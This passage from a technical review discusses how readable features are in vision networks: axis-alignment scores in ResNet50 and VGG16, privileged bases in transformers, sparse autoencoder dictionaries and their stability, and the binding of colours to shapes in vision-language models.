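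The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, these scores correspond to an even spread over about 195 units (38 per cent) and 166 units (32 per cent) respectively. Rinkus estimates that a code in Sparsey uses 5 per cent of a mac's cells. If the elements were spread that evenly over the layer, they would not be a sparse distributed code in Rinkus's sense, although the 2024 version calls them one.

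But real elements need not weight units evenly. An element with one entry of 1 and 511 entries of about 0.03 also scores 0.40. An observer could estimate its coefficient fairly well from the strongest unit alone, which would be impossible if 195 units contributed equally. The average score doesn't distinguish these cases.

If the 512 entries were the absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution, the score would be about 0.21. Both networks score well above this, which is consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that features align with units more than chance would predict.

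The same spread also scores higher in a wider layer. An even spread over 20 units scores 0.50 in a layer of 64 units but 0.92 in a layer of 2,048. Some layers of ResNet50 have 2,048 units, while VGG16's convolutional layers have at most 512, so greater width is unlikely to explain ResNet50's lower score.

Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 scores lower because it has more superposition. The score can't establish this, because an element can spread over many units even when there are enough units for every feature. The example with the cat face, car front and leaf has three features and three units, so it has no superposition, yet each of its elements scores 0.43. ResNet50 also uses batch normalisation, unlike the original VGG16, and Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes features line up less well with units. Colin and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract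 of the published version, where they describe the lower alignment as consistent with "potentially more superposed representations".

### Which model looks more readable

The choice between units and dictionaries affects how the two models compare. In the tests with units, people scored 76.2 per cent for ResNet50 and 77.1 per cent for VGG16, which is not a significant difference. VGG16 was also slightly ahead on the automated measure of Zimmermann and colleagues, at 89.3 per cent against 87.4 per cent. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 was ahead, at 85.1 per cent against 81.5 per cent.

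Colin and colleagues argue that tests of single units underestimate ResNet50 because its features are spread over more units. This fits the axis-alignment scores and is a good reason not to rank models by their units alone.

The new ranking is less secure than the advantage of elements over units. Colin and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.016 for the difference between the models, but this comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that ResNet50 can only be better. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The margins also account for differences between participants, but not for the chance that the 80 units picked from each model were unusually clear or unclear. The study compares only two models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show that axis alignment causes the change in ranking.

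People can also do well by ruling out the wrong image, and the control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* showed that this helps more for some models than for others. Colin and colleagues did not run that control on VGG16 or on dictionary elements, so part of the 3.6-point difference could come from this kind of guessing.

### How far the advantage extends

Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged the category control only partly successful. The set of 50,000 images has 50 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 400 images chosen at random would include an average of 0.4 from any one class. Exact matches must often have been impossible. The problem is worst for a unit that responds to something like fish scales, because most fish activate it strongly and few will be among the 400 weakest images.

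Each dictionary also had only ten elements, learned from the 300 images (0.6 per cent of the set) that most excited one unit. This is a sensible way to test whether a unit mixes several patterns, but the elements don't form a dictionary for the whole layer. They might change if the method also used images that activate the unit weakly. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by learning much larger dictionaries from a layer's activity on many images.

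The method of selecting images may account for part of the advantage. A unit's strongest images need to share only one activation, while images with a high coefficient for the same element share a pattern across the layer. Any method that groups images by the activity of the whole layer might select images that look more alike. Such groups would still help an observer, but they wouldn't show that the elements are the features the network uses. A useful control would group the 300 images by layer activity in another way, such as K-means, and test whether people did as well.

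All three experiments measured only whether people could recognise what the most strongly activating images had in common. For single units, Zimmermann and colleagues had found that accuracy fell sharply with slightly less extreme images. Colin and colleagues didn't repeat that test with dictionary elements, so it is unclear whether people could interpret a moderate coefficient. Other measures of interpretability might also give a different answer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several common measures for learned visual dictionaries and found that they did not correlate with one another. Nor did they correlate with a score, checked in a user study, for how well a written description of an element predicts where it will be active.

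A more practical test is whether elements help people predict what a model will do. Fel and colleagues tried this with CRAFT on a model that told huskies from wolves and had a hidden bias. By the last of three sessions, people who had seen CRAFT's elements predicted the model's decisions correctly 85 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for people without explanations. The elements did not help with a model that distinguished two species of fox, where people scored 53 per cent with them and 59 per cent without explanations. Neither test included explanations based on single units.

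## Reading features in vision transformers

People can tell what many single units in a convolutional classifier respond to, even if learned dictionaries give somewhat clearer features. There is less reason to expect readable units in a vision transformer, because its layers pass information through a vector whose individual coordinates need not mean anything.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. It turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. In ViT-B, a common mid-sized version, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. Attention lets a patch take in information from other patches, and a feed-forward block processes each patch separately. Both parts take the patch's vector as input and add their output to it. Researchers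 call this running total, which connects the first layer to the last, the residual stream.

### Coordinates that a rotation can scramble

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, "red" has the direction (1, 0), and a later unit reads it with the weights (1, 0). The unit's weighted sum is 1. If we rotate the direction and the weights by 45 degrees, both become (0.71, 0.71), and the sum is still 1. If we apply the same rotation to every set of weights that reads from the stream or writes to it, the network computes the same function, but "red" is spread over both coordinates.

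Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried a random rotation on a language model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced a normalisation step that depends slightly on the choice of axes. The rotation then changed the model's error by less than training from a different random seed did.

As in convolutional classifiers, units behind a nonlinearity do have preferred axes. A feed-forward block computes

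φ(*xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂

where φ acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose that φ is a rectifier and two hidden units have sums of 1 and −1. The rectifier turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a rotation by 45 degrees came first, the sums would be (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves alone, and rotating back would give (1, −1). The rotation has changed the result, so the network can't treat these axes as interchangeable. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) draws the same line in a mathematical analysis, which finds privileged axes in a transformer's feed-forward and attention branches but not in its residual stream.

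Some units in vision transformers seem to have a clear meaning. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that neurons in models like CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, respond to concepts rather than visual patterns.

Training can also align the residual stream with its axes. In the language model, Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. They then trained a model with a different random rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. This model performed as well as the original, even though its stream showed no sign of preferred axes. They tentatively attribute the alignment to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, simple gradient descent would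 produce the same model after a rotation, but Adam would not.

The resulting alignment is weak. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one language model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so the axes are not arbitrary, but it is too small for single coordinates to be a good guide to features. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes are also consistent between brains and convolutional networks.

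### What a sparse autoencoder does

To find features in the residual stream, most researchers now use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary from a layer's activity. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) sets out the standard design, which has four steps:

1. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes one coefficient for each dictionary element: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ).
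2. A sparsity rule limits activity. One version adds a penalty, λΣ|*z*ᵢ|, to the training objective. Another, TopK, keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to 0.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the elements: *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ. Each column of *W*ₔ is one element.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

This is the same kind of decomposition as the matrix factorisation used on ResNet50, but the encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, which makes it practical to learn thousands of elements from millions of patches.

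For example, suppose three features share two coordinates and have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder uses the same directions as its weights. If only the first feature is present, the encoder's sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The rectifier removes the negative values, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. If the first two features are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder picks out the right two features but at half strength, so it rebuilds the vector at half its length.

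A TopK autoencoder may keep 38 of 7,680 coefficients, or 0.5 per cent, which is sparser than the 5 per cent of cells that Rinkus estimates for a Sparsey mac. But the mac's active cells, one in each minicolumn, together represent one feature, while the 38 coefficients are meant to represent 38 different features of the same patch. Each coefficient, unlike a Sparsey cell, should therefore be readable on its own. A coefficient of 0 doesn't prove that its feature is absent, however, because the feature might have been the 39th strongest.

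### Tracing features from layer to layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 such features, from all layers of three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels or captions) and an ordinary classifier. In a blind test on the classifier, the researchers and 16 non-experts judged whether they could interpret features and single neurons from the images that activated them. Both groups rated the features higher than the neurons in every layer.

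The neurons in this test seem to have been coordinates of the residual stream, because the autoencoders took their input from there. Of all the units in the model, these are the ones we have the least reason to expect to be readable. Hidden units in the feed-forward blocks would be a stronger baseline. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies such units outside vision.

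Early layers mostly contain features for colours, lines and other patterns within one patch. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. The second layer has curve detectors that together cover all angles, like those in convolutional networks. Later features are more abstract, including one for the foreheads of various animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some represent things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

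The study also estimates how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. For an earlier feature with activation *u* and a later one with activation *d*, the importance of the link is

(∂*m*/∂*d*) × (∂*d*/∂*u*) × (*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the network's score for a class and *u*′ is the earlier feature's median activation. Suppose that the earlier feature is 3 above its median, that each unit of *u* adds 0.5 to *d*, and that each unit of *d* adds 2 to the class score. The link's importance is then 3. The method picks the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, choosing the features with the strongest links to those already selected.

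To test such a circuit, the researchers set each component outside it to that component's median value and measured how much of the class score remained. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Circuits of features | Circuits of neurons | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 94% | 61% | 30% |
| DINOv2 | 85% | 43% | 28% |
| CLIP | 82% | 32% | 27% |

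The selected features therefore account for most of the decision, but the evidence about how they build on each other is less complete. Removing the selected features from one layer reduced the activity of those in later layers by about 54 per cent on average, so much of the later activity had other sources. The method also averages each feature over all patches, so it can show that fur and pointed ears both support "fox", but not whether they belong to the same animal.

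### Whether people can locate and describe features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand autoencoder features from six transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn general representations for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed 13,400 of them, which came from 377 people.

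For each of 559 images, the researchers took the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words.

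A click scored 50 per cent if the activation there equalled the average for the image and 100 per cent if it was the highest. Colin and colleagues describe 50 per cent as chance level, but random clicks would often score lower. If 80 per cent of the pixels have below-average activation, a random click scores 35 per cent on average.

They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, measured by a separate image-text model, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

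| Model | Training | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure. The smaller ViT-S also beat all four, although it led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than one point in the location task. People's confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in both location and agreement.

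The choice of features may have helped the supervised models. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories, and models trained on category labels probably have more features that match those categories. The comparison is therefore fair for features used in classification but might not hold for all the features a foundation model represents.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to show this. All their correlations between readability and accuracy in classification or segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a moderate trade-off is still possible even though not even the strongest correlation was statistically significant.

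The best predictor of readability was what they call locality, which is high when a feature is active in only a small part of the image. They calculated it by applying Hoyer's formula to the pixels of a heatmap, whereas the ResNet50 study had applied the formula to the units that make up a dictionary element. Locality is unrelated to localist coding, since a feature spread over all 768 coordinates can have high locality, and a feature with its own unit can have low locality if it responds to the whole background.

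Across the six models, locality correlated with the location score (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The first correlation is partly circular, because the locality measure and the right answers in the clicking task come from the same kind of heatmap. Agreement is scored without heatmaps, so its correlation is better evidence that people find compact features easier to understand.

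### Whether a description predicts activity

A feature's name is more useful if it predicts where the feature will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this test for autoencoders trained on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs:

1. Find the ten images that most strongly activate a feature, divide each into a four-by-four grid, and have a model write a caption for each square.
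2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of the images and ask what they have in common.
3. Give it that description and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The table summarises the results for three kinds of autoencoder. At each step, matching pursuit selects the element that best fits what is left of the vector.

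| Sparsity rule | Coefficients active | Variance explained | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All of them reproduced the activations well, but the descriptions predicted activity poorly. In the best of the 27 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.43, which explains less than a fifth of the variation. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that people can name the features.

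Some of the low scores have causes other than the features themselves. A caption of one square can leave out the detail that matters, and the first two kinds of autoencoder were hardly sparse. Half or a fifth of their coefficients were active, compared with 0.5 per cent in the study of six transformers. In a small survey, people's scores correlated with the language model's (0.62 over 14 images) but were somewhat lower. For a feature that responds to branches, the language model scored 0.66 and people averaged 0.51.

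The test is also lenient because it includes few moderate activations, the range where people's understanding of single units had broken down. It takes names from a feature's strongest images and checks them against other very strong images and random ones. The clicking and describing tasks likewise explained each feature with only its nine strongest photographs. A name that fits a feature's strongest images may not fit its ordinary activity.

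### When a second dictionary differs from the first

Autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts often learn different dictionaries, though they should learn the same one if they find the features that the network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries of 131,000 elements for a language model shared only 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the model's features.

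Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. They paired the elements of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. They concluded that roughly half the elements reappeared in the second dictionary and half were new, but the average could also be 0.5 if every element had a mediocre match.

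*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports less discouraging results for its six transformers. The share of features with a match in a second dictionary ranged from 50 per cent in CLIP to 84 per cent in DINOv2, though any similarity above 0.5 counted as a match. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's location score by more than 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the most stable features but the lowest location score, so a feature can be reproducible and still be hard for people to understand.

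Some of the instability may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones often belong to a small subspace that recurs in every run. If activity varies within a plane, for example, one run might describe it with horizontal and vertical elements and another with two diagonals. Both pairs describe the same plane, and there is no special reason to treat either pair as the features.

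The training objective can also merge or split features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. If beaks and feathers always appear together, one element can represent both with one coefficient instead of two. Splitting can also reduce the number of coefficients used. A large dictionary can represent a husky with one element that combines "dog" and "husky" instead of a separate element for each. The "dog" coefficient may then be 0 for huskies, so anyone who reads it as a dog detector will miss them.

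A high reconstruction score can hide large errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few enormous activations put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction holds 97 per cent of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses 10 per cent of the rest loses only 0.3 percentage points from its total score. In one model, an autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

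The same direction made the features that seemed most important especially unstable. Different runs reconstructed it from different sets of elements, and on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, runs shared between 73 and 99.5 per cent of their top 50 features. But the share over the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so removing the direction fixes only part of the problem. Vision transformers also have unusually large activations in some background patches, so their reconstruction scores may need the same check.

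Fel and colleagues restrict the dictionary's elements to make it more stable. In an archetypal autoencoder, each element has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Ordinary autoencoders can place an element anywhere, including in directions that no image produces. With this restriction, dictionaries were about as stable as those from older methods such as matrix factorisation.

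The restriction can also exclude the correct feature. If a feature never occurs alone, every real vector that contains it also contains something else, and no average of those vectors isolates it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version whose elements can lie slightly outside the range of the data. It reconstructs the data as well as ordinary autoencoders do and remains stable. However, two runs can agree because they share a restriction, so stability does not show that they have found the network's own features.

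### Colours and shapes in vision-language models

A dictionary might have readable elements for "red" and "circle" without showing whether the circle is red. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often attach a property to the wrong object. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes these mistakes from reports of objects that aren't there, which can occur even when the model attaches every property to the right object.

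Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined how one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, represents coloured shapes. They showed the model single objects and measured the similarity between its representations of them. A compositional code should make a red circle partly similar to a red square, while a code with a separate representation for each combination should make it no more similar to a red square than to a blue triangle. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the pattern for separate representations. The 0.63 is weaker evidence for separate representations than it looks, because a purely compositional code for four colours and four shapes would have the same correlation with that pattern.

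The result shows that the model reuses its representation of red for different shapes, as the semi-local code does. This doesn't establish that "red" has its own unit, since rotating the representations leaves all the similarities unchanged.

A transformer has a separate vector for each patch, so position could distinguish two objects, but attention can still have difficulty picking out one of them. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a match score. Suppose the target is a red circle and each matching property adds 2 to a patch's score. Before normalization, the target's patch has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, a patch with one matching property has about 7.4, and a patch with none has 1. The target gets 73 per cent of the attention among 20 objects that share neither property, but only 27 per cent among 20 that each share one. Haputhanthri and colleagues found this kind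 of interference in Qwen2.5-VL, where attention went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a property with the target.

The evidence that shared neurons cause these errors is weaker. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* reports that when CLIP was given the phrase "a green square" and an image without one, the regions that mattered were a red square and a green circle. It also describes a neuron that responds to both circles and squares, and reports a weak correlation between how many neurons two features share and how hard they are to tell apart in CLIP's output. The measured neurons are outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which go directly into the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on them individually, so a rotation could produce the mixed responses without any superposition.

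Some failures may lie in how a model uses its information rather than in what it represents. According to *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), probes that focus on one part of an image can recover which colour goes with which shape. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that earlier studies relied too heavily on linear probes. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, which can't select black circles and white triangles from a semi-local code, so its failure doesn't prove the information is missing.

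Handling objects one at a time seems to solve the problem. Molmo, another vision-language model, learned to write each object's coordinates before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moves from object to object as it does so, although nobody trained the attention directly. When they swapped the attention patterns for two objects, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL to point in the same way, which eliminated its binding errors on their tasks.

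An observer can also use position to infer which features belong together. If "red" and "circle" are both active in a patch that shows a single object, they probably describe that object. This is safest in early layers, because attention moves information between patches, and by later layers a feature may be active away from its object.
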